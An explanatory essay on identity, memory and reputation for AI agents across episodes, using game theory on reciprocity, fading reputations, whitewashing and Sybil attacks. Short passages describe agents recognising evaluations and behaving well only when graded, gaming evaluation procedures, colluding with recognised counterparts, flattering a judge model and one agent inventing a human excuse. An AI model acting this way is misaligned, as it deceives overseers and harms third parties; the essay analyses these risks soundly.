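# Should AI agents carry reputations between interactions? Identity, memory and recognition across episodes

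## Episodes, identities and three kinds of recognition

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by searching a catalogue, exchanging messages, placing an order or paying. Agents increasingly deal with one another, and some meet the same people and agents many times. Their developers decide what links one meeting to the next. They can give an agent a lasting name, so that others can judge it by its past behaviour. They can also give it a memory of its own or have it start afresh each time.

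Suppose a purchasing agent buys cardboard boxes for a small manufacturer. Every Monday it negotiates price and delivery with the same packaging company's selling agent. Last week the boxes came late and thinner than promised. This Monday, the purchasing agent might remember the thin boxes, and the selling agent might remember that this buyer gives way on price after two refusals. Other manufacturers might hear about the boxes. The purchasing agent might also notice that this Monday's negotiation is a rehearsal its own company has staged to check on it. Each of these would change how someone behaves, and a designer can try to allow some and prevent the rest.

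Agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on Claude models traded real belongings for 69 employees over one week and closed 186 deals without asking anyone to approve them. The closest example of a longer relationship is a simulation. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), language models ran online shops for a simulated year and could return to the same suppliers repeatedly. About a quarter of those suppliers turned fraudulent.

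### Episodes, identifiers, memory and reputation

An episode is one bounded interaction, such as a conversation, a task or a round of a game. When it ends, the software may clear the agent's working context, which is the text the model can read as it decides what to do next. Each Monday's negotiation is an episode. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar unit, the "instance", which is roughly one chat session with one user. Fan and colleagues, however, count the whole simulated year as a single episode.

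Whoever writes the rules partly decides what carries over between episodes. An earlier protocol for negotiations among several language models treated each negotiation as self-contained. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) keeps the same group together through a sequence of negotiations and changes the protocol, so that trust formed in one can affect decisions in the next.

A persistent identifier is a name, cryptographic key or account that stays attached to an agent from one episode to the next. Others can file what they know about the agent under it, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history (a comparison from Chan and colleagues), but the identifier alone reveals nothing about conduct. It is often unclear what the identifier refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that internet standards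 engineers have been imprecise about the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. The box buyer's account might stand for the software product, this running copy or the manufacturer.

An agent's memory is whatever it can retrieve from earlier episodes, and it is often stored outside the model. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on a Claude model with no memory between sessions. The surrounding software gives the model a document describing Ada's identity and values, along with relevant notes from past sessions. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further and treats the agent's identity, memory and code as what persists, so an operator can replace the model. It also raises the question of whether two running programs with copies of the same memory would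 both be the original agent.

An agent's reputation is what others believe about its future conduct because of its recorded past conduct. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives the example that a sensible person would rather buy a watch from an established jeweller than from a stranger on a subway platform. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) uses the word for the record itself, a summary indexed to the agent's identity. The difference matters a little because two people can read the same record and expect different conduct from the agent.

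Reputation and memory can exist without each other. The purchasing agent may forget everything on Sunday night and still have a reputation in the packaging company's files. Or it may keep a full record of its past interactions while everyone it meets takes it for a newcomer.

### Who recognises what

The word "identity" tends to blur different things together. *Synergy* (2026), a design for agents on an open network, groups the track record by which others judge an agent with the agent's own sense of self across its memories and relationships. At least three abilities need to be distinguished, because they bring different benefits and dangers.

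An agent is recognised when others can link it to its past conduct. Without that link, as *Synergy* puts it, "every interaction starts from zero". The main hope is that recognition will deter bad conduct, since a seller that expects buyers to remember thin boxes has a reason to ship good ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists reputation among preventive controls but notes that it needs a persistent identity, because an agent could otherwise return under a new one. Other uses have little to do with deterrence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that IDs can help investigators after an incident and let them restrict the particular agent that is causing harm, but also that attackers can use the same IDs to single out agents and their users.

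The people behind the agents could lose privacy as well. Flanagan imagines a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their current employer finding out. No single party to the booking needs all of this information, but an identifier that works across services could let someone piece it together.

Counterpart recognition is the agent's ability to tell that it has met the other party before, or that the other party is a copy of itself. A purchasing agent with this ability can reward a reliable supplier and stop trusting a bad one. Recognition does not always require memory. In *Project Deal*, a buying agent mentioned that it was Claude and wanted nineteen ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and the selling agent was delighted that they would go to "a fellow Claude". *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025)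 found that language models can often tell from subtler cues which family of models a partner belongs to, most reliably when it is their own, and that they adapt to what they know about a partner's identity. The adaptation included useful changes, such as adjusting to a collaborator's abilities, and less welcome ones, such as playing to the known preferences of a model that was acting as judge.

Even what a model counts as a copy of itself depends on its training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to regard themselves as their weights together with their tools, access and memory. These models identified an identical deployment as themselves in 85 to 100 percent of cases. The danger of recognition between agents is collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of outsiders or of a rule that binds them. Two agents that know each other well might settle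 into comfortable terms at the manufacturer's expense.

Situation recognition is the agent's ability to tell what kind of episode it is in. One agent in *Project Deal* seemed to lack it when it explained a slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human on the internet instead of fully grasping its position as an AI agent. Situation recognition becomes a problem when the episode is a test, because evaluation awareness, the ability to tell an evaluation from real use, allows an agent to behave well only while someone is grading it. Any record it earns that way will mislead the people who rely on it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives a related worry, that agents can optimise strategically against evaluation procedures, as one of three reasons why existing reputation mechanisms fail in marketplaces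 for software-engineering agents. An agent can recognise a test without a persistent identity or memory of earlier episodes, since the wording of the task may be enough.

### How information gets from one episode to the next

A manufacturer that wipes its purchasing agent's memory every Sunday closes one route by which an episode can affect later ones. At least four more remain, and other parties control most of them.

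The agent's own memory belongs to its operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change its configuration (the model, instructions, tools and memory that together produce its behaviour). In practice the model also influences what the agent remembers. In *E-Commerce Bench* the software begins to drop the oldest messages once the transcript reaches 120,000 tokens (word fragments), which happened 1,495 times over 90 simulated years. Only a notebook of at most 20 entries is exempt, and the model chooses what to write in it. If the model does not record that a supplier cheated, it may later approach that supplier without recognising it.

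An agent cannot change what its counterpart remembers about it. *SPAR* (2026) concerns a selling agent that refines its strategy over many sessions with business customers, whereas earlier sales agents worked within a single session. A buyer's operator can change only what such a seller sees, for instance by opening a new account.

Through a shared registry, parties can learn about interactions they took no part in. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, sort agents' memories by who may write to them: a single agent, an organisation, or a community whose members have no common authority to vouch for them. Their system, Cairn, is a community memory. An agent looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and afterwards submits a rating between 0 and 1. Anyone may read the scores, but submitting a rating requires a key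 from the service. Whoever runs the registry decides how much each rating counts.

That second power is considerable, as Cairn's arithmetic shows. An agent with no ratings has a score of 0.5. One rating of 0, at full weight, pulls the estimated average down to 1/3, but the formula gives a single observation a confidence of only 1/4 and fills in the rest with the neutral value:

¼ × ⅓ + ¾ × ½ ≈ 0.458

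So one complaint, honest or malicious, barely moves the score. Evidence also loses half its weight every three days. If the manufacturer rated the seller 0 on Monday, that rating would have about a fifth of its weight left by the following Monday. The seller cannot speed up its recovery by rating itself, because only fresh evidence from others keeps a score away from neutral. A registry for weekly purchases would probably need a longer half-life.

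The model's developer controls retraining. Hu and colleagues stress that a model's weights do not change while it is in use, so the model learns nothing from a bad rating alone. But if the developer later trains on transcripts of past negotiations, the lessons can reach every agent that runs the new version, possibly including the selling agent on the other side of the negotiation.

Finally, agents leave traces in their environment. Chan and colleagues treat separate instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as the same user's bank account. The box buyer shares many things with its earlier selves, such as an unpaid invoice, a half-empty warehouse and last week's email thread. Whoever can add or remove these traces controls them, though perhaps nobody thinks of them as memory. If an operator erases the agent's notes but leaves the invoice,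 this Monday's episode still depends on last Monday's.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

To study how a shared history affects conduct, game theorists reduce the purchase to two moves for each side. The seller can ship the boxes it promised (cooperate) or thinner ones (defect). The buyer can pay in full (cooperate) or invent a complaint to hold back part of the money (defect). Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The table uses payoffs with which *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models, and they make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

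| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Buyer defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 2 by paying in full and 3 by cheating. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by cheating. Cheating is better by 1 either way, and the same holds for the seller, so both defect and each ends up with 1 when each could have had 2. Game theorists say that defection "strictly dominates" cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs and need not guess at the other's reasoning. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

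Real purchases are more complicated than this game, because courts enforce contracts and a buyer can refuse to deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a variant in which either side may opt out for a payoff between 1 and 2. Defection no longer dominates, because opting out is the better reply to a player who defects. The plain version is still the right place to start, because it gives the players no reason to cooperate in a single round. Any cooperation that appears once they meet again must therefore come from the repetition or from what they know about each other.

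In a repeated game, the continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the present one. If δ is 0.98, the two agents can expect 1/(1 − δ) = 50 rounds, or about a year of weekly rounds. Steady cooperation is then worth 100 to each of them on average, and steady defection 50. δ can also be read as the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. The mathematician John Nash noticed this equivalence around 1950, in comments on an early experiment with the game. Whether the prospect of earning 100 rather than 50 deters an agent from defecting for an extra point today depends on how the other agent responds to a defection.

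Reciprocity can be direct or indirect. In direct reciprocity, a player rewards or punishes someone for what they did to that player. For example, the purchasing agent remembers the thin boxes and withholds payment the next week. This requires counterpart recognition and a good chance of meeting again. In indirect reciprocity, a player rewards or punishes someone for what they did to others. A manufacturer who has never dealt with the packaging company might turn it away because of the boxes. This requires that strangers can recognise the seller and that someone passes on its record. Tewolde and colleagues test both kinds. In one arrangement, the same two players meet repeatedly. In another, each player gets new partners every round and sees how those partners behaved before.

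Indirect reciprocity also needs a rule for judging the record. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains the distinction between an action rule, which prescribes how to treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, which determines how each action changes the actor's reputation. The assessment rule is harder to get right. Suppose the registry shows that the packaging company once refused to ship an order. The refusal was a defection if the customer was honest, but a punishment if the customer was a known cheat, and other sellers may depend on someone being willing to punish cheats. To distinguish the two cases, the record must include the customer's history as well as the company's actions, and perhaps the history of those the customer dealt with.

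## How a remembered history deters defection

A buyer that remembers thin boxes can respond by never cooperating with that seller again. Suppose both agents in the weekly purchase follow the same rule: cooperate until either side defects, then defect in every later round. Game theorists call this rule "grim trigger". With the payoffs in the table above, a seller that always ships good boxes earns 2 a round, which comes to 2/(1 − δ) on average over the whole relationship. A seller that ships thin ones earns 3 once and 1 in each round after that. Good boxes are at least as profitable when

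2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ leaves 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so cooperation holds when

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2

The top of the fraction is what the seller gains by cheating this week. The bottom is the difference between what it earns by cheating a buyer that still trusts it and what it earns from one that no longer does. At δ = 0.98, honesty earns the seller 100 and cheating earns it 52. At δ = 0.4, cheating earns more than honesty, 3.67 compared with 3.33, because the relationship will probably end before the seller loses much from the punishment.

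The buyer has no reason to abandon this punishment, since defecting is the best reply to a seller that is also defecting. But to carry it out, the buyer must recognise the seller and remember what it did. If an operator wipes the buyer's notes every Sunday and keeps no other record, the seller faces a series of single rounds and can cheat in all of them.

Deterrence often doesn't require punishing forever. If both agents respond to cheating by defecting for two rounds and then return to cooperation, a seller who cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next two rounds. The seller does at least as well by being honest when δ + δ² ≥ 1, or when δ is above about 0.62. The milder rule also limits the damage from misunderstandings. Under grim trigger at δ = 0.98, if a single batch of boxes got damp in transit, each agent would lose 49 on average.

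### When partners change

Now suppose every agent meets a new partner each round, so an agent that is cheated cannot retaliate. Both agents in a meeting choose whether to help. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, where b is larger than c. (In the box purchase, c = 1 and b = 2, and each side also receives 1 regardless.) Agents help unless they know that their partner has defected before, and each new partner learns of a past defection with probability q.

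An honest agent earns b − c per round. An agent that defects gets b in the first round without paying c. Its record is then spoiled whatever it does, so it has no reason to help anyone again, and it collects b only from partners that have not heard. Honesty is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δ(1 − q)b/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and cancelling leaves c ≤ δqb, or

q ≥ c/(δb)

With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the threshold for q, the chance that a partner hears of past defections, is 0.625. At that value, honesty and cheating both earn 5. Cheating earns 6 if only half of partners hear and 2.8 if nine in ten do. When q is 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b = 1/2, the same as for fixed partners, so in this model a perfect registry among strangers deters defection as effectively as a partner's own memory.

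As δ approaches 1, the free gain in the first round becomes negligible and the threshold falls to c/b. Nowak and Sigmund derived the same ratio in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), where strategies spread by earning more than their rivals and nobody has to plan ahead. The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* also give this ratio. In that paper, a defector among cooperators gets the full reward for cheating with probability 1 − q and the mutual-defection payoff with probability q. In the box purchase, the defector's average payoff is 3(1 − q) + q, which is no more than the cooperators' 2 once q reaches 1/2.

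The derivation assumes that each partner hears of a defection independently, that records never name the wrong agent, and that a bad mark lasts. It also assumes that the cheat cannot return under a new name and that news of the defection arrives before the next meeting. If the news takes L rounds to arrive, δ to the power L replaces δ in the formula. At δ = 0.8, q must then be at least 0.78 for a delay of two rounds and 0.98 for three. With a delay of four rounds, even perfect reporting does not deter defection.

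The most delicate assumption is that refusing to help a known defector does not harm an agent's own standing. Suppose every refusal counted as a defection, even when the partner deserved it. An agent that met a known cheat could then save c by refusing, but would spoil its record. The cheat faced the same choice when it first defected. So whenever q is high enough to make honesty worthwhile, it is also high enough to make helping the cheat worthwhile, and nobody carries out the punishment.

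A better assessment rule removes the conflict. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that evolution in their model favours a norm that gives people a good reputation for refusing to help a bad individual and a bad reputation for helping. Justified refusals also leave a good reputation intact under the "leading eight" norms discussed in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, and cooperation approaches 100 percent when everyone adopts one of these norms.

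Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, use a much more limited record. A player gets a mark only for defecting against a cooperator, and only that player's next partner sees it. In their model, clearing marks at random never makes more cooperation possible, because it only weakens the punishment for defection. They also found that when the gain from a single defection is large, adding honest players can reduce cooperation, because honest players are the ones worth exploiting.

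### Cooperation without recognition

Agents can sometimes sustain cooperation even if they can't identify one another. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gave an example in which each player knows only what happened in its own meetings. Each player cooperates until it first sees a defection, and from then on defects against everyone it meets.

A seller that ships thin boxes therefore turns one buyer into a defector. In the next round, the seller and that buyer can each turn another player into a defector, so the number of defectors can double every round. In a population of 1,000, defection could spread to everyone in about ten rounds. The seller eventually meets partners who defect because of its own defection, and for a patient seller the loss from those meetings outweighs the original gain.

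Players may not pass the defection on. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that a player who has seen one defection early on believes that almost everyone else is still cooperating. The player can slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate, and may prefer to do so despite the loss. Kandori's rule overcomes this only if a player loses a lot by cooperating with a defector, and the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

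Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round, a random draw that all players see may trigger an amnesty, which sends everyone back to cooperating. Players don't fear starting a collapse if amnesties are too frequent, and they don't want to spread one if amnesties are too rare. Ellison chose the amnesty probability at which a player who thinks everyone is cooperating is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A player who has seen a defection then prefers to defect, because one more defector makes less difference when there are already several. Forgiveness helps here because it makes players willing to punish, whereas in Li and Lukyanov's model they are willing without it.

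Ellison also showed that very patient players don't need the public draw. They can treat the game as several separate games played in turn, for example one in odd rounds and another in even rounds. Each game then has longer gaps between its rounds, so players give less weight to its future payoffs and the punishment is softer.

Spreading defection also works poorly in markets where a victim gains nothing by refusing the next partner. A buyer who has met one bad seller may still do best by trusting the next, who is probably honest. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in which buyers wait to punish until they expect that enough sellers have turned bad to make refusal worthwhile.

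Even one mistake is harmful in an anonymous population, because its victim cannot tell who is to blame and punishes everyone. Under Kandori's rule, a single accidental defection ends cooperation. Under Ellison's version with amnesties, cooperation survives small, independent errors. Without the public draw, errors still eventually end cooperation, but patient players can earn nearly full payoffs if errors are rare enough.

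Players who always defect damage cooperation more than occasional errors do. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that if each player has some fixed chance of being a habitual defector, cooperation almost disappears from a large anonymous population, no matter how patient the others are. A normal player who switches to permanent defection makes the population look as if it contained one more habitual defector. If players already expect about 100 of them, the switch changes the probability of anything they could observe by at most about 4 percentage points. The others can hardly respond to such a small change, so the switch goes almost unpunished. A few badly configured agents might undermine cooperation in the same way in a market without identifiers. If players could recognise one another, each could stop dealing with the defectors.

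Records of past deals do not help much if they show that a deal failed but not whose fault it was. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study a population where a deal succeeds with probability p if both sides cooperate and always fails otherwise. Partners see each other's past successes and failures. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by what mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection. If partners never settle for an outcome that is worse for both than another they could sustain, any cooperation requires

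p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)²

The box purchase has g = (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1, so cooperation would require p = 1, and any noise rules it out. If g were 0.2, a success rate of 56 percent could be enough. Fixed partners lose less as noise increases, because a failed deal damages only their own relationship, while in a community it also leads innocent players to defect.

### The folk theorem and its cost

Kandori also considered players who carry a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that everyone updates by a common rule. Patient players can then reach any mutually beneficial outcome. This result is one of the folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games. In the version for two players who observe each other's moves, if the players are patient enough, some equilibrium produces any pair of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than it could guarantee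 alone.

Steady cooperation is only one possible outcome. The seller might ship thin boxes every fourth week while the buyer always pays in full, because each expects the other to defect permanently if it departs from this pattern. The buyer then averages 1.5 and the seller 2.25. Both averages are above the 1 that each would get from mutual defection, so neither will break the pattern if δ is high enough.

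Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, even with perfect memory. If each agent expects the other to defect whatever has happened so far, neither gains by cooperating. The conditions δ ≥ 1/2 and q ≥ c/(δb) therefore establish when cooperation is possible. Whether agents cooperate depends on what they expect of each other, which a registry alone does not determine.

### Reputation as a belief about type

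In the models so far, a reputation is only a convenient description of an equilibrium. Mailath and Samuelson point out that in these models, a seller's past good deliveries, however many, give customers no reason to think another has become more likely. Another approach treats reputation as a belief about what kind of player someone is. Most sellers may be opportunists, but a few might behave in a fixed way, and customers learn from past conduct which kind they face.

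David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed this idea in 1982 to explain games with a known last round. In one such game, an incumbent shop faces a series of possible rivals, each of which decides whether to enter the market. If a rival enters, the incumbent either fights it, at a loss to both, or accommodates it. The incumbent has no reason to fight the last rival, so the last rival enters. Fighting the one before would then deter nobody, so that rival enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rival. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, asks what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do after watching the incumbent fight the first 100. According to the standard argument, it should still enter.

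The solution is to allow a small chance that the incumbent is a tough type that always fights. An ordinary incumbent then benefits from fighting early, because rivals that take it for the tough type will stay away. Rivals enter only in about the last log μ/log π rounds, where μ is the initial chance of the tough type and π is the probability of a fight at which a rival is indifferent about entering. If a rival would gain 1 from accommodation and lose 1 in a fight, π is 1/2. If μ is also one in a thousand, rivals enter only in about the last ten rounds, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000.

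The same reasoning can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Suppose each player thinks the other might be committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. An opportunist will then cooperate until near the end, because defecting early would reveal that it isn't committed to tit-for-tat.

An experimenter could test this account on people by showing one player in each pair how the other had behaved in an earlier game. A player whose past is revealed should find it harder to pass for a more cooperative type, so an opportunist with a bad record would have less reason to cooperate early on. Because players could no longer change their earlier behavior, the test would measure how people respond to an existing record, not whether the prospect of a record deters them from defecting.

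Explanations of this kind depend on which unusual type people have in mind. For instance, a small chance that the incumbent always accommodates would change nothing. In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed more generally that a patient player is guaranteed a minimum payoff in every equilibrium, provided that others give some probability to the type this player would most like to be taken for. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this result with a seller who meets a new customer each round. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

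| | Customised order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the seller always prefers low effort. Customers prefer the customised order if they think high effort is more likely than not. Suppose they initially see a 1 percent chance that the seller is a committed type, who always makes a high effort, and an opportunistic seller imitates that type. Each time customers think high effort is less likely than not and then observe it, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability they assign to the committed type. Seven doublings would raise that probability from 0.01 to 1.28, but it cannot exceed 1, so customers can be surprised in this way at most six times.

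In every other round the buyers choose the customised order and the seller earns 2. Even if all six bad rounds come first and the seller earns nothing in them, its average payoff, discounted by δ each round, is at least 2δ⁶. This minimum is 1.77 at δ = 0.98 and approaches 2 as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.8 it is 0.52, less than the seller could earn from low effort. No equilibrium can give the seller less than this minimum, because the seller could always imitate the committed type instead. Greater patience therefore rules out outcomes that are bad for the seller, whereas under the folk theorem it makes more outcomes possible.

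The result applies to one patient seller facing customers who each buy once. The argument can fail when both sides are patient, as when two agents meet every Monday. A buyer who will return next week has to consider how the seller would react to a change in the buyer's behaviour. The buyer may suspect that the good service will stop as soon as it starts to trust the seller. Wolitzky cites a theorem by Cripps and Thomas (1997) showing that two equally patient players can both end up with almost nothing, even though they want the same outcome.

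### Reputations that fade or do harm

Sellers can also lose the reputations they build. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed this in 2004 for customers who observe a seller's conduct imperfectly. Suppose customers see only whether boxes survive transit. Good boxes sometimes break and thin ones sometimes survive, but over many deliveries customers can tell that good boxes survive more often. If the seller is an opportunist, customers will eventually become almost certain that it is not the committed type.

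In Wolitzky's explanation, customers who have seen a long run of sound deliveries expect more of the same and blame one broken box on bad luck. An opportunistic seller can then profit by occasionally cutting corners. It keeps doing so, and after enough breakages customers recognize that it is opportunistic. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the seller's payoff measured from the start. That payoff depends mostly on the early rounds, and the seller may not lose its reputation until much later.

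A reputation can last if customers think the seller's type might change. Suppose each round carries a small, constant chance that a new seller has taken over, much as an operator can replace an AI agent's model. Customers then can't be sure from old evidence what the seller is like now, so the seller still has a reason to behave well.

In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki describe a market where concern for reputation destroys good service. Half of all cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up, but only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Drivers see which repairs earlier customers received, but not which ones they needed.

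Suppose a driver gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. Drivers who expect honest mechanics to do the right repair will hire a mechanic if the chance that the mechanic is bad is at most 2/3. A bad mechanic replaces engines twice as often as an honest one, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. If drivers put the chance just above 1/2, one more replacement pushes it past 2/3 and nobody hires the mechanic again. A patient, honest mechanic will therefore do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine. But drivers can foresee this, and a mechanic who always does tune-ups is wrong half the time, so they stay away as soon as that chance exceeds 1/2.

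The same problem then arises just above 1/3, and after that just above 1/5. When the mechanic is more patient, a smaller initial suspicion can ruin the market. A selling agent that sometimes has good reason to refuse an order would face similar pressure if its record listed refusals without the reasons.

### How much history customers should see

Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, shows that a longer record does not always make customers better off. Customers in the model see how many times a seller behaved well and badly in its last K deals, but not in which order. Similarly, TMall displays counts of positive and negative reviews from the last two weeks, and eBay from the last few months.

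Suppose a seller can make goods to a buyer's specification or cheat by shipping standard ones, and the buyer would return part of the order only if the chance of being cheated were above 20 percent. Suppose also that an opportunistic seller cheats once every K deals. A buyer who sees one bad deal on the record knows that the seller is an opportunist but not how long ago the deal took place, so the chance of being cheated this time is only about 1/K. If K is 4, that chance is 25 percent, so the buyer returns part of the order and the seller has a reason to behave. If K is 10, the chance is 10 percent, so the buyer keeps everything and the seller can go on cheating in every tenth deal.

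A longer record lets more customers see each offence but gives each of them less reason to act on it. Pei proves that customers do almost as well as possible in every equilibrium if the length of the record, K, is below a certain cutoff, and that they can do worse if K is above it. The patient seller can secure a good payoff by acting honestly even if K is 1.

The conclusion depends on the market. In Pei's model, good work costs the seller less when the buyer is trusting, because customised goods are hard to resell if the buyer sends them back. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), whose model Wolitzky summarises, instead assume that cheating becomes more tempting as customers become more trusting. They also let customers see exactly when the seller last cheated. In their model, limited memory produces cycles in which trust builds gradually and the seller exploits it as soon as the visible record is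 clean.

All of this assumes that sellers cannot edit their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) lets players remove entries between meetings, as a firm might by persuading customers to delete bad reviews. A player can then erase its latest entry and present the same record as before, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects by at least some minimum amount. Because its prospects cannot improve without limit, it cooperates in only a limited number of rounds, which are a negligible share of a long enough life.

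The ability to add false entries has the same effect if the genuine ones are noisy. Players with very short lives do not cooperate in this model either, because they have too few future interactions to benefit from a good record. Players with lives of intermediate length can sometimes cooperate, depending on the payoffs and on whether they can add entries or remove them. An agent that can take a new name without penalty can erase its record more crudely, by abandoning every entry at once.

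## What happens when an identity can be discarded

Reputation does not deter defection if new names are free and partners treat an unknown name as well as an established one. In the earlier example with changing partners, with b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, an agent that always helps earns 1 a round, or 5 over its expected life. An agent that refuses to help, collects 2 and renames itself each round earns 10 over the same period. Better reporting does not help, because even if every partner hears of every defection (q = 1), the reports are about a name the agent no longer uses.

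Abandoning a name to escape its record is called whitewashing, and people did it long before AI agents could. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the members discovered her lies and drove her away, she appeared in other groups with new stories.

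### Dues for newcomers

Partners cannot punish an agent that has abandoned its name, but they can make a new name less attractive. Suppose a newcomer must help for one round and receive nothing. An established agent that defects saves 1 now, but it then returns as a newcomer and misses a benefit of 2 in the next round. That benefit is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 today, so defecting is no longer worthwhile.

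Partners cannot tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so they demand dues from both. An honest newcomer's expected total falls from 5 to −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3. Partners could reduce this loss a little by demanding dues at random in 62.5 percent of cases, because the expected penalty for renaming would still be 1, the same amount a defector saves.

Friedman and Resnick study a large population with the same payoffs. In each round a fraction α of the players leave, the same number join, and random pairs play. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but names cost nothing. In their "paying your dues" equilibrium, established players cooperate with one another and newcomers cooperate with everyone. Established players defect against newcomers just often enough to make renaming unprofitable. If mistakes are rare, the average payoff, as a share of what full cooperation would bring, is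 about

1 − α/(2 − α)

A player stays for another round with probability 1 − α, so δ = 0.8 corresponds to α = 0.2 and a payoff of 89 percent. If 2 percent of players leave each round, the payoff is 99 percent. The population loses less than the newcomers do because established players keep part of what newcomers give up.

Established players could demand dues from newcomers only after a round in which an established player had defected, but this rule would spare few honest newcomers because players make mistakes. If nobody did, no newcomer would ever owe dues. But if each of 1,000 players slips up 1 percent of the time, a round without any defection happens only about once in 23,000 rounds, so newcomers nearly always owe dues.

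Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does appreciably better than dues when the population is large, fewer than 30 percent leave each round and there is a small, fixed chance of mistakes. Their proof has two main steps:

- Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers, or someone would defect and come back under a new name. Players cannot avoid this by making the treatment of all newcomers depend on each defection, because one defection more or less is hardly noticeable in a large population.
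- The cheapest way to create this gap is for an established player to defect against a newcomer, which takes 2 from the newcomer but gives 1 to the established player. If newcomers instead start with low-stakes dealings among themselves, they lose the same opportunities and nobody gains.

Friedman and Resnick conclude that positive reputations alone can sustain "quite a lot, but not complete cooperation", so reputation can work even when new identities are free, as long as a good reputation has to be earned. Hu and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that reputation formally requires costly identities.

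People already give newcomers worse terms than those with an established reputation. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped to established buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. Similarly, a new packaging company's agent might have to accept payment after delivery.

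A marketplace could also charge an entry fee for each name. This wastes nothing if the marketplace shares the money among existing participants, but people who expect to leave soon may not get their fee back. It is also hard to set a fee that suits everyone. Suppose α is 0.1, so that full cooperation is worth 10 over an average stay, and suppose rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. To stop a rich player from defecting for a gain of 1, the fee F must satisfy 0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1, so F must be at least about 111. Poor players will not pay 111 for something worth 10. A fee that deters a large company's agents could keep out a hobbyist's agents.

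Friedman and Resnick preferred a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once, but then someone has to check who already has one.

### One operator, many names

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that participants in a large network practically cannot do this checking among themselves. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that pass for independent parties. If a manufacturer asks five other buyers about the packaging company, the packaging company might be running all five identities.

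If no authority vouches for them, two identities can prove directly that they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone. For instance, each might have to solve a computing puzzle within a short time. But a party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests happen at different times, it can reuse the same computer to pass as any number.

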